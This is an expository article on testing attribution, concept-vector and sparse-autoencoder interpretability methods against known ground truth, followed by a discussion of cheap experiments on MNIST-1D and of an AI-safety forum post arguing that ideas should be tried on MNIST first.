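To find out which measure best identifies good attribution maps, researchers generated images of circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, with random colours, sizes, angles and positions. The backgrounds came from the crowded *Where's Waldo?* picture books and had the same distribution for all six classes. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on backgrounds they had not seen in training. The researchers made maps with ten attribution methods and compared them with the ground-truth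 pixels. ARCC had the highest correlation with how well the maps matched those pixels, and Average Drop had the lowest. On FunnyBirds, another generated dataset, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good.

The high accuracy makes it likely that the networks used the shapes, but doesn't show that they used every pixel. A network might recognise a filled circle from its edge and the colour at its centre. The inside of an empty circle is also informative, because it distinguishes the circle from a filled one. If the ground truth contains only the outline, a map scores lower for correctly highlighting the inside. Domeniconi and colleagues argue that a map should show what the model uses rather than what a person expects, so a mismatch between the ground truth and the pixels the network uses matters more for them than for Clark and colleagues.

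They also introduced RefineCAM, which multiplies the detailed but noisy map from an early layer by the coarser maps from all later ones, so that only areas that score highly in every layer remain. On ImageNet photographs, RefineCAM raised the average ARCC score in 13 of 20 combinations of network and method. For GradCAM++, a common type of class activation map, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer. RefineCAM lowered the scores of four of the five methods on Swin-Tiny.

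These scores show that RefineCAM often does well on ARCC, the measure its designers had just proposed. Comparing its maps with the ground-truth pixels of the generated shapes would have been a more direct test, but the reported results for RefineCAM all use ARCC on photographs.

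## Testing interpretability methods when the model's computation or concepts are known

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a trained network that ignores some of the ground-truth pixels. They trained it on just two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left corner, and the other showed a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right corner. The network classified both images correctly. They then tested it on the outer shapes and the central shapes separately. It recognised both classes from the outer shapes but only one from the central shapes, which is no better than guessing. A correct attribution map for this network would therefore leave out the centre.

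### A network that counts pixels

Zhang and colleagues also set every weight of some networks by hand, so that they would know exactly which pixels each network uses. One of these networks counts the white pixels in a black and white image, divides the count by 30 and outputs the remainder. An image with 100 white pixels gives 10, because 100 = 3 × 30 + 10.

Ten convolutional layers do the counting. In the simplest version, every filter weight is 1 and the filters move by their own width, so each response is the sum of one block of pixels, and later layers add up the blocks. Seven fully connected layers then find the remainder, using only weighted sums and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a count of 100, the steps are:

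1. Subtract 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120 from the count and replace negative results with zero, which gives 100, 70, 40, 10, 0.
2. Subtract from each number the one after it, which gives 30, 30, 30, 10, 0.
3. Remove every 30, which leaves 0, 0, 0, 10, 0.
4. Add up what is left, which gives 10.

The third step has to detect the number 30. If *r* is the ReLU function, *r*(*x* − 29) − *r*(*x* − 30) is 0 for whole numbers up to 29 and 1 for larger ones. Subtracting *r*(*x* − 30) − *r*(*x* − 31) leaves 1 for 30 and 0 for every other whole number. The network then subtracts 30 times this result.

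Each white pixel adds one to the count, so the ground-truth score is 1 for every white pixel and 0 for every black pixel. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks) matched these scores almost perfectly. GradCAM, a type of class activation map, did worse because enlarging its coarse grid blurs together the scores of nearby pixels.

The perfect scores are limited evidence that the methods work, because the correct map is identical to the image. A method that returned the image without using the network would also score perfectly. The experiment used random and constant maps as baselines but not the image itself, which Clark and colleagues did include in XAI-TRIS.

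The ground truth also depends on the choice of reference image, which attribution researchers call the baseline. Black pixels get a score of zero only because the baseline here is all black. The network is as sensitive to black pixels as to white ones, since turning a black pixel white would raise the count to 101 and the output to 11.

### Colours, baselines and unfamiliar inputs

In a second task, each image contains patches of four colours on a dark grey background, and the hand-built network outputs the colour with the most pixels. The ground truth is 1 for pixels of that colour, −1 for pixels of the other colours and 0 for the background. A method can no longer succeed by returning the image, because a correct map has to distinguish positive pixels from negative ones.

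Zhang and colleagues evaluated the maps with F1, which combines the share of a map's score that falls on the right pixels with the share of those pixels that the map covers. A method passed if its F1 was at least 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Failed with a black baseline, passed with the true grey one |
| Occlusion, which covers small areas and records the change in output | Failed with a black baseline, improved greatly with the true grey one |
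| DeepSHAP | Found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign |
| LIME | Passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into regions |
| GradCAM | Passed when only pixels of the winning colour counted |

The baseline result is the most useful in practice, because nobody knows the correct baseline for a photograph. The background has a brightness of 20 out of 255, so it looks almost black, yet its small difference from pure black determined whether Integrated Gradients passed.

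The colour network also has a deliberate fault. Colours it was not designed to handle switch on extra channels with random connections to the counting layers, much as unfamiliar inputs can cause unpredictable responses in a trained network. The researchers used this fault to test measures for evaluating attribution methods, such as Insertion, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of their attribution scores and records the output. The correlation between Insertion's ranking of the methods and the ranking based on ground truth was 0.02 with the fault and 0.42 without it.

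These figures are uncertain because the comparison covers eight methods, so chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. The rankings in the paper's appendix also give −0.36 for the faulty network, not 0.02. Agreement was poor in both cases, but the experiment can't show how much of that was due to the fault. For the pixel-counting network, where replacing a white pixel with a black one creates an ordinary image, the correlation was 0.94.

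The hand-built networks are similar in size to trained ones but behave less like them. The pixel-counting network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small residual network. But a detector for orange (255, 127, 0) doesn't respond to a pixel whose red value is 254. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, so a method based on small changes to the input could fail on the hand-built networks and still work on trained ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones. In their view, a failure proves only that a method isn't reliable for every network of this general type, and passing doesn't prove that it is.

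### Two networks trained on the same pictures

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used trained networks instead. They knew that some pixels mattered more to one network than to another, though not exactly which pixels each network used. Their benchmark, BAM, consists of 100,000 images made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten kinds of object appears equally often in each of ten kinds of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

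| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object's pixels are therefore essential to the object network and useless to the other, so a good attribution method should give them much higher scores for the object network. Among the pixel-based methods, GradCAM showed the largest difference.

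Yang and Kim also varied how much an object mattered. They trained ten more scene networks, with a dog in every image of anywhere from one scene class to all ten. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in every class, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. GradCAM's scores for the dog declined similarly as it appeared in more classes. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, outlined the dog whether or not it mattered.

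In another test, they optimised a dog-like patch so that adding it to an image left the network's outputs almost unchanged. For most methods, the patch changed the average score of the area it covered by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. GradCAM and the plain gradient did much better. This test is less convincing, because the patch's pixels can have strong effects that cancel out, in which case a map should highlight some of them. A method that gives the same map for every image would also pass.

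BAM's networks learned from data, so they avoid the artificial behaviour of the hand-built ones. A method that gives the dog the same score in both networks has missed a known difference. Passing shows only that a method can detect a large change in importance, not that it selects the right pixels within the dog. Yang and Kim describe BAM as an easier test than natural images, so a method that fails it will probably fail on natural images too, though passing doesn't guarantee success on them.

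### Which shape covers more area

Researchers can predict how much each pixel should contribute if the label follows from a simple formula. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, did this to test methods for use in climate science. They placed circular and square frames in images of 65 by 65 pixels, with frame pixels equal to 1 and all others equal to 0. The network had to say which shape covered more area in total:

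score for "circles" = (pixels in circular frames) − (pixels in square frames).

If the answer is "circles", circle pixels should have positive scores and square pixels negative ones. In one image, a circle covers 342 pixels and two squares together cover 255. The squares reduce the network's confidence in the correct answer, so a map that gives all three shapes positive scores is wrong.

The researchers trained a convolutional network on 450,000 images, and it classified just over 99% of the test images correctly. The table gives approximate correlations between the maps and the ground truth in their worked examples.

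| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP with different rules for convolutional and fully connected layers | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP, gradient multiplied by input | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| LRP using only positive contributions | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The last method found all the frames but gave them the same sign. Mamalakis and colleagues write that the best and worst methods were the same across many images, though they don't give those figures.

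They also subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the network's first layer so that its outputs stayed the same. For a model with one input and the output 3*x*, this means replacing *x* with *z* = *x* − 1 and computing 3*z* + 3. Before the change, multiplying the gradient by the input gives 3 for a frame pixel (*x* = 1) and 0 for a background pixel (*x* = 0). Afterwards, it gives 0 for the frame and −3 for the background.

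On the images, too, gradient multiplied by input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and most versions of LRP gave no score to the body of the frames. Deep SHAP's maps hardly changed. The original test had favoured the methods that failed here, because the correct score for every pixel with a value of zero was also zero.

The shift test is the strongest part of this benchmark because, unlike the correlations in the table, it doesn't depend on which pixels the network uses. A network could estimate the area of a square frame from its side length and thickness, without counting every pixel. Mamalakis and colleagues argue that the network is accurate enough to make the formula a fair standard. The close match with the best version of LRP supports this argument, but a correlation of 0.5 could still partly reflect what the network learned.

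### Concept vectors and the Elements dataset

Attribution maps show which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not whether the network was responding to colour, shape or texture. Researchers often investigate this with a concept activation vector, as defined in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They collect images that contain a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network. The vector is the direction in which the classifier's score for stripes increases fastest.

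The TCAV score is the share of images of a class, such as zebras, for which a small step in this direction raises the network's score for that class. On BAM, TCAV followed the changing importance of the dog slightly better than GradCAM did.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Elements dataset to find out when such vectors mislead. Each image contains several objects, and the program controls each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. To recognise the class "striped triangles", a network has to find both properties in the same object. Generating an Elements image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for CLEVR, a dataset of rendered three-dimensional shapes. This speed matters because each experiment needs its own version of the data.

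The researchers trained networks on three versions of the dataset that differed only in how red and triangles were related. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The vectors for the two concepts became more similar from one version to the next, and in the third they were almost the same.

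This affected the explanations for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, red did too. If one unit in the network responds to red and another to triangles, the classifier for red can give both units positive weights, because every image with a red object in the second version also contains a triangle, while only some of the random images do. A step along the vector for red then raises the score for the class, even if the network's answer depends only on the triangle unit.

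Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the high score for red is misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. They are probably right, but a red object is always a triangle in this version, so a network could use red as additional evidence without making any mistakes. Changing the colour of one object and measuring the effect on the class score would show whether the network does this, and Elements makes it easy to generate the pairs of images needed.

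Vectors from different layers can also give opposite results. In one example, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer. On a scale from 0 (layers split evenly between positive and negative) to 1 (all layers agree), the average agreement was 0.84, but 23% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less. The problem also occurred in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, where the average was 0.87 and 14% of combinations scored 0.5 or less.

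Some disagreement between layers is unavoidable because a fixed vector in one layer doesn't usually correspond to a fixed vector in the next. For example, adding 1 to the input of a ReLU raises its output by 1 if the input was 2, but has no effect if the input was −3. A contradiction between layers shows that a score from a single layer isn't enough to describe the network, but it doesn't show which layer to trust.

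Concept vectors can also include position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors trained on stripes or triangles on the left had high scores, while vectors trained on the same features on the right often did no better than random vectors. The network had to be sensitive to position to solve this task, so the result confirms that the method can detect this sensitivity. Researchers could use vectors like these to test whether other networks are sensitive to position.

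### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a vector for it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that instead learns its own list of directions. It approximates a layer's activations *a* by a sum

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …,

where the *d*s are the learned directions and nearly all of the *f*s are zero for any one input. The hope is that each direction stands for one recognisable feature, such as yellow legs on a bird.

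To test this, researchers can change one feature of an image and see which *f*s respond. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) introduces two datasets of edited image pairs for such tests. One, synCUB, starts from bird photographs with labelled attributes, such as leg colour and bill shape. Each edit changes one attribute, using another image as a guide to how that attribute should look. If an edit turns yellow legs black, for example, the *f*s for yellow and black legs should change, but those for bill shape should not.

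Edited photographs give less control than a program that draws each object. An automatic check flagged 54% of the bird pairs for manual review, and the researchers kept 2,933 of the 3,063 pairs. For synCOCO, which is based on photographs of everyday objects, they kept only 2,534 of 9,000. An unexpected response can come from the autoencoder, the network it describes or an accidental change in the picture. A response from the right feature *f* shows that it follows the edited attribute, but not that the network uses the attribute to make its prediction.

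*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the benchmarks that researchers use to compare autoencoders. It generates the activations from a list of known features rather than from images. One part has 92 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a particular feature is active. Only some of the features are in the autoencoder's list, so researchers can check whether a benchmark gives lower scores when the relevant feature is missing.

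Other tasks combine two or three features, because a human concept may not match a single direction. A network might represent capital L and lower-case L with separate directions. An autoencoder that finds both has described the activations correctly, even if no single direction matches the label "L". The same could happen with "red" or "striped" in an image network. This test is also partly artificial, since it assumes that activations are combinations of separate features. A benchmark that gives wrong results even under that assumption is hard to trust, but one that works there may still fail on the activations of a trained network.

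### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

Researchers can also keep the computation secret and ask others to find it. Stephen Casper relabelled the MNIST digits as 0 or 1 according to a hidden rule and trained a small convolutional network on the new labels. The network classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. He then published the network and challenged researchers to recover the rule and explain how the network applied it.

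Casper gives the labeling rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The rule compares each digit with one particular image of a 1 by adding up the absolute differences between their pixels. The label is 1 if the total is small or large, and 0 if it is in between.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge by working backwards from the output. They plotted the activations of the 200 units in the last hidden layer along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The points formed a V, with images labelled 0 at the corner and images labelled 1 along both arms. They then generated the input that most strongly activated each unit. Some of these inputs looked like a 1, and others looked like a 1 with light and dark reversed.

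Casper had released the image of the 1 as a hint. It lay at the far end of one arm of the V, and its negative matched the direction of the other arm. After trying several measures of similarity, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn settled on

*s* = Σ *x*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − ½),

where *x* is the digit and *t* is the hint image. They predicted 0 when *s* fell within a middle range and 1 otherwise, which matched 96.2% of the network's answers.

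This looks different from Casper's rule but is nearly equivalent. If each pixel of *t* is either 0 or 1, and those of *x* lie between 0 and 1, then |*x*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ| = *t*ᵢ − 2*x*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − ½). Adding this up over all pixels gives

distance = Σ *t*ᵢ − 2*s*.

The first term is the same for every digit, so *s* decreases as the distance increases. The remaining difference comes from grey pixels in the hint image.

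Matching the network's answers doesn't prove that it works this way inside, so the two researchers also intervened in its activations. They identified 48 units that detected the 1, 31 that detected its negative and 121 that seemed to do nothing. When they held the 48 units at their lowest values, performance fell to chance on images resembling the 1 but hardly changed on images resembling the negative. Switching off the 31 units had the opposite effect. Setting the units to zero instead had given confusing results, because the resting value of the 31 units was below zero.

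A stricter check, called causal scrubbing, replaces each unit's activation with its activation on another image that should have the same effect if the explanation is correct. For example, the 121 unused units can take their activations from any image. When all 200 units' activations were replaced this way, the network gave the same answer for 93% to 94% of images. The whole analysis ran without a GPU and needed about 13 GB of memory.

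Casper considers this a clear success for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its weights and activations, because the people who solved the task hadn't chosen it. But he regrets publishing the hint, which let one person find the rule just by experimenting with the model's inputs and outputs. Finding the rule is therefore weak evidence for any particular tool. The interventions are better evidence because they test predictions about individual units.

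They also leave about 6% of the network's answers unexplained. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, the AI alignment research organisation ARC holds that an explanation should make it possible to estimate a model's loss from its mechanism. ARC compares these estimates with ones obtained by running the model on sample inputs. Meeting this standard for Casper's network would mean predicting how often it gets the hidden rule wrong, which can't be done from the rule alone.

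Casper's second challenge used a transformer trained on pairs of numbers labeled by a more complicated rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the transformer worked, but argued that recovering the original program from it was not feasible. The network seemed to label new pairs by interpolating between nearby examples instead of following the program's steps. Casper accepted the solution with reservations. Failing to recover a rule does not necessarily mean the interpretability method failed, because the network may never have learned the rule in that form.

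## What cheap experiments have found, and whether the results carry over

Casper's network was small enough to analyse without a GPU, and most experiments on MNIST-1D need similarly little compute. Greydanus and Kobak report that theirs run within minutes on a GPU and often on an ordinary processor. A researcher can therefore repeat an experiment many times with one setting changed, which is rarely practical with a large model. However, these experiments are of little use if the results hold only for 40-point signals.

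| Experiment on MNIST-1D | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Finding a sparse subnetwork and testing why it works | Two days of a researcher's time |
| Reproducing double descent in a fully connected network | 25 minutes of computing |
| Learning a good learning rate | About a minute on a CPU |
| Learning a new activation function | About an hour on a CPU |

The figures for the subnetwork and for double descent come from Greydanus, and the other two from the summary by Beebe and colleagues.

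### Pruning and the layout of the surviving weights

Pruning removes the many weights that a trained network can usually do without, normally starting with the smallest. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their original starting values and trained it again. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this produced subnetworks with less than 10 to 20% of the original weights that matched the full network's accuracy after a similar number of training steps. Most researchers had believed that such sparse networks would train badly from scratch. Frankle and Carbin called the subnetworks winning tickets because they thought the surviving connections had been lucky in their starting weights.

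Greydanus suspected that the pattern of surviving connections mattered too. He found a ticket on MNIST-1D that kept only 8% of the network's weights and compared it with the full network under several conditions.

| Condition | What happens to the layout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original signals | Unchanged | The ticket beats the dense network |
| Reversed signals | Points move, but neighbours stay neighbours | The ticket still wins |
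| Shuffled signals | Neighbours are separated | The ticket loses much more of its performance |
| New random starting weights | Unchanged | The ticket still beats the dense network |

Suppose a hidden unit has kept its connections to points 10, 11 and 12. After the reversal, those inputs carry the values that used to be at points 29, 28 and 27, so the unit still receives three neighbouring values from the signal, whereas after the shuffle it receives three unrelated ones. The results therefore suggest that pruning had left the network's hidden units connected to small windows of adjacent inputs, similar to those in a locally connected network.

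Greydanus checked this by counting how often surviving weights in the first layer were next to each other. If 8% of the weights survived at random, a hidden unit would keep about three of its 40 connections. Each of its 39 neighbouring pairs would survive with a probability of 0.08², or 0.64%, which makes one intact pair for every four hidden units on average. The ticket had many more intact pairs than that.

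A likely reason is that neighbouring points in these signals have similar values. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so neighbouring weights tend to grow together and then survive pruning together. But correlations may not be enough, since Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected networks developed local filters on images with sharp edges and not on Gaussian images with the same pairwise correlations. Pruning a network on a Gaussian version of the signals would help to show whether pairwise correlations are enough.

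The shuffled test shows that a winning ticket found on one layout suits that layout, not that winning tickets need image-like data. A fully connected network treats all orderings alike, so if Greydanus had searched for a new ticket on the shuffled signals, he should have found one just as good, with its connections in the shuffled order.

Greydanus's result with new starting weights contradicts the original explanation, though the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) describes the original tickets as trainable only from the same starting weights, but reports that keeping the signs of those weights was enough. A fresh random draw changes about half of the signs, so the MNIST-1D ticket apparently worked without the original signs too. However, Greydanus showed only that the reinitialised ticket beat the dense network, which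 doesn't rule out some additional benefit from the original weights. The dense network is also easier to beat on MNIST-1D than on MNIST, where there is little left to gain. On MNIST-1D, a fully connected network fits every training signal but gets only 68% of the test signals right, so removing connections that encourage overfitting can help a lot.

The effect carried over from small images to ImageNet, but only after a change to the original procedure. Roy, Carbin and colleagues (2019) mention evidence against the hypothesis in deeper networks. They found winning tickets for ResNet-50 on ImageNet when they reset the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training instead of their initial values.

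Greydanus hoped that someone would also look for local connectivity in lottery tickets from large networks. A large network that has to learn locality, such as a vision transformer, would be more informative than ResNet-50, since most of ResNet-50's filters already cover small windows.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model is just large enough to fit every training example.

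Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are *n* training examples, each with *p* independent Gaussian inputs, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². With fewer inputs than examples, the noise adds an average of

σ² *p* / (*n* − *p* − 1)

to the squared test error. With more inputs than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest total squared size, and the noise then adds

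σ² *n* / (*p* − *n* − 1).

For *n* = 40 and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Inputs | 20 | 35 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 80 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error caused by noise | 1.05 | 8.75 | 38 | 40 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.11 |

Near 40 inputs, the model has barely enough freedom to reproduce the noise in the labels, and it often needs enormous weights to do so. With 400 inputs it can spread the same adjustment over many small weights, which hardly affect its predictions for new examples. (The table leaves out the error from whatever part of the true pattern the model misses.)

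Greydanus found the same pattern on MNIST-1D by widening a fully connected network. A convolutional network had a much weaker peak at the same place. He also reported in 2020 that the position of the peak depends on the loss. With squared error, the peak was at *nK* parameters, where *K* is the number of outputs. With negative log-likelihood, the usual loss for classification, it was at *n*, regardless of *K*.

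For 4,000 training signals and ten digits, these thresholds are 40,000 and 4,000 parameters. A network with one hidden layer of *h* units has 41*h* + 10(*h* + 1) parameters, counting the constant terms, so the peaks should be near 784 and 78 hidden units.

Counting equations explains the threshold for squared error. The network has to produce *K* particular numbers for each of *n* examples, which takes about *nK* adjustable parameters. Log-likelihood requires less, because the network classifies an example correctly as long as it scores the right digit above the other nine. This makes a lower threshold plausible but doesn't explain why it should be exactly *n*, and Greydanus reports the formula as an observation without deriving it. The generator makes the formula easy to test. With five templates instead of ten and the same 4,000 signals, the squared-error threshold should drop to 20,000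 parameters and the log-likelihood threshold should not change.

Double descent also occurs outside toy data. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) observed it in machine translation and in image classification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with noisy labels. Their work came out a year before MNIST-1D, so the 25-minute experiment reproduced a known effect. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can study double descent with little compute, but much weaker evidence that something discovered on MNIST-1D will turn up in large networks.

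### Pooling and the size of the training set

Pooling makes a convolutional network less sensitive to small shifts but discards information. To test whether it also reduces the number of examples a network needs, Greydanus trained networks with different pooling methods on training sets of different sizes. He had seen no published answer to this question.

Pooling helped when training examples were scarce. Beebe and colleagues specify that this was pooling without striding, in which the window moves one point at a time and the output is as detailed as the input. The benefit disappeared when there were plenty of examples, but the 2020 paper is inconsistent about whether pooling then made little difference, as the main text says, or hindered performance, as the caption of the graph says.

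Greydanus tentatively suggests that pooling is a mediocre built-in assumption, better than nothing when data are scarce but too restrictive when they are plentiful. With many examples, maximum pooling also did worse than L2 pooling, which takes the square root of the sum of squares. The windows (0, 1, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 4) both have a maximum of 4, but their L2 values are 5.1 and 8, a difference that a network with enough data may be able to use.

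This agrees with the proofs about sample complexity, in which a network with a suitable architecture needs fewer examples than another network to learn the same structure. The exact point at which pooling stops helping probably won't carry over to photographs, because it should depend on the noise, the range of shifts and the network, which all differ there.

### An activation function that did not transfer

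The clearest attempt to take something new from MNIST-1D to larger data involved metalearning. In metalearning, an inner loop trains a network as usual, and an outer loop then changes some property of that training so that the next inner loop ends with a lower loss.

For example, suppose a network has one weight *w*, its loss is *w*² and the inner loop takes a single step from *w* = 1 with learning rate η. The gradient is 2, so the new weight is 1 − 2η and the new loss is (1 − 2η)². The derivative of that loss with respect to η is −4(1 − 2η), or −3.2 at η = 0.1. Because the derivative is negative, the outer loop raises the learning rate until η = 0.5, where the single step reaches the minimum. According to Beebe and colleagues, the same method settled on a learning rate of 0.62 on MNIST-1D, whether the initial rate was too high or too low.

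A real inner loop has many steps, and the derivative has to pass back through all of them. This takes a lot of computation, and mistakes are hard to find because each loop has its own settings. It makes sense to get such a program working on a tiny dataset first.

Instead of the learning rate, Greydanus then optimized the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. He started from ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, and let a second network alter its shape. On MNIST-1D, the learned function gave accuracy more than five percentage points higher than the standard functions ReLU, ELU and Swish. It had an odd shape, changing direction twice, whereas ReLU never falls as its input rises. Earlier searches for activation functions had taken days on large clusters of processors.

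When Greydanus used the new function in convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it performed about average among the functions he compared. It lowered training loss especially well early on, which the outer loop had rewarded, but its final test loss was unremarkable. He suspected that repeating the search on larger models and datasets would produce a function at least as good as the best hand-designed ones, but left that for future work.

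The function may have failed to transfer because the search rewarded fast early progress, which could have tuned it to short training runs. A long training run on the original network would have tested this. The original network was also probably fully connected, like the one in the learning-rate experiment, in which case the transfer changed the architecture as well as the data. Trying the function in a convolutional network on MNIST-1D would have shown which change mattered. Both experiments would have needed little compute.

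### The case for trying ideas on MNIST first

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a forum post about AI safety research, makes a stronger claim for small data. Its author, a joint first author of the work on subliminal learning described below, proposes that a good method should work at every scale. Nobody knows what future AI systems will look like, so a method that depends on some quirk of today's language models may fail on later systems. The post therefore recommends trying each new idea on MNIST first, rejecting it if it can't be applied or doesn't work there, and otherwise moving on to more realistic tests.

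The other part of the argument is speed. The author trained 256 MNIST classifiers for ten passes each through the data in 15 seconds on one A100, a data-centre GPU. At this rate of 171 passes per second, the 150 training runs needed for the noise curves described earlier would take about nine seconds.

One of the author's three examples of MNIST being useful in AI safety research is gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data, so that different parts specialise. The first successful experiment used MNIST and came a few hours after the idea. Over the following months, the team extended the method to language models and reinforcement learning.

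Another project studied unlearning, which means training a network to behave as if it had never learned something. Early on, the team became fairly sure that the forgetting would last if they trained a new network from random weights to imitate the outputs of the one that had unlearned, because the copy would pick up the behaviour without any knowledge hidden in the old weights. They also suspected that fine-tuning, or further training of the existing network, could never remove such knowledge reliably, and two of them tested this on MNIST. To make a trained network forget the digits 2 to 9, they fine-tuned it until its outputs on all ten digits almost matched those of a second network trained without 2 to 9. When they then trained both networks on the digits 2 to 9, the fine-tuned one learned them much more easily, because its weights still held information about them.

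This strengthened the team's suspicion. Experiments with language models gave essentially the same results, and NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025. The author concedes that another fine-tuning method might remove more information.

The third example is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. The team had trained a GPT-4 model on number sequences generated by another GPT model and found that it picked up a preference for a particular animal. They worried that they were fooling themselves, or that the effect was specific to language models. So they built a version with MNIST classifiers, first transferring a bias towards answering "0" and later the ability to classify all ten digits.

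Of the three, subliminal learning is the best evidence that a small experiment can settle a question about large models, because the question was whether the effect is general. An effect that appears in both a language model and a digit classifier can't depend on language. It could still have different causes in the two models, and its strength in one doesn't predict its strength in the other.

But the author chose these three projects, and all of them succeeded, so they don't show how many ideas worked on MNIST and later failed, or how many good ideas a researcher following this rule would have discarded. The same limitation applies to the author's list of techniques that MNIST experiments helped establish, which includes convolutional networks, dropout and the Adam optimiser. The author also says that some of that foundational work now seems irrelevant to understanding language models,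 perhaps because researchers spent too long on one easy dataset.

An invented example shows why those missing numbers matter. Suppose 10 out of 100 ideas would work in large models, and a test on MNIST passes 8 of those 10 and 30 of the other 90. A researcher who continues with the 38 that passed raises the share of good ideas from 10% to 21% but loses two good ideas. If half of the good ideas work only in larger models, 5 of the 10 pass. The share then rises to 14%, and the researcher loses five good ideas.

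### The author's own exceptions

The author calls the omniscaling assumption false but useful. Learners work well partly by exploiting patterns specific to their data. Language models exploit the variety of natural language and its use of discrete words, and MNIST has nothing comparable.

Small tests also don't help a researcher who wants to understand one particular language model, or how AI systems write code, because a digit classifier can't stand in for either. Someone who already gets quick results on the real problem has little reason to switch to an artificial one. Some properties, such as introspection, can be studied only in large systems. The author also considers AI systems that do AI research a central source of catastrophic risk, and experiments on that risk need a system capable of something like research. Large language models are also practical to study because researchers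 can ask them questions.

The value of small tests also depends on how AI develops. If powerful AI turns out to be a scaled-up version of today's language models, experiments on those models are a better guide than MNIST. The author finds small tests more helpful if AI develops in a different direction. Even then, success on MNIST isn't enough, and anyone who presents it as evidence should explain how the method would apply to a real system and why it ought to work there.

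One of the author's decisions shows how the rule can go wrong. In 2022, the author asked whether reverse-engineering a network's operations could explain how it classifies MNIST digits. The author reasoned that a small fully connected network might classify digits accurately without containing any algorithm that a person would find satisfying, concluded that the same was true of language models, and never pursued the subject. But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn later explained most of the answers of Casper's small network for relabelled MNIST digits. The author could reply that this network labelled digits by an unusual rule designed for the challenge. Still, the author should have examined a small network, which would have taken little effort, instead of relying on an argument about what it might contain.

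### Whether MNIST is too easy

A commenter on *Omniscaling to MNIST* agrees with starting small but considers MNIST a bad place to start. Logistic regression nearly solves it, so networks trained on it often don't need to do any interesting computation. Many good ideas work only above some minimum scale, and a researcher who relies on MNIST will discard them. Other ideas work only on easy datasets like MNIST and, in the commenter's view, CIFAR. MNIST's small size also doesn't save much time, because GPUs are efficient with large matrices and spend most of their time on overhead when the matrices are tiny.

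Logistic regression classifies only 32% of MNIST-1D's digits correctly, so the dataset avoids the complaint that such a simple model does too well. Fashion-MNIST, which another participant in the discussion suggests as an alternative, is more open to that complaint because logistic regression reaches 84% on it.

The complaint about interesting computation is still partly valid. A network with a few filters for each of the ten templates, to allow for different widths, could probably classify most signals by finding the largest response. This takes more than a linear classifier, but it requires little reasoning and no combining of parts into larger parts, so studying such a network would not show how deep networks build up complicated features.

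The training set contains only 160,000 numbers, which makes it harder to test ideas that need a minimum scale. Researchers can add noise or movement to make the task harder, which helps identify ideas that work only on easy data, but the harder versions still use the same ten templates.

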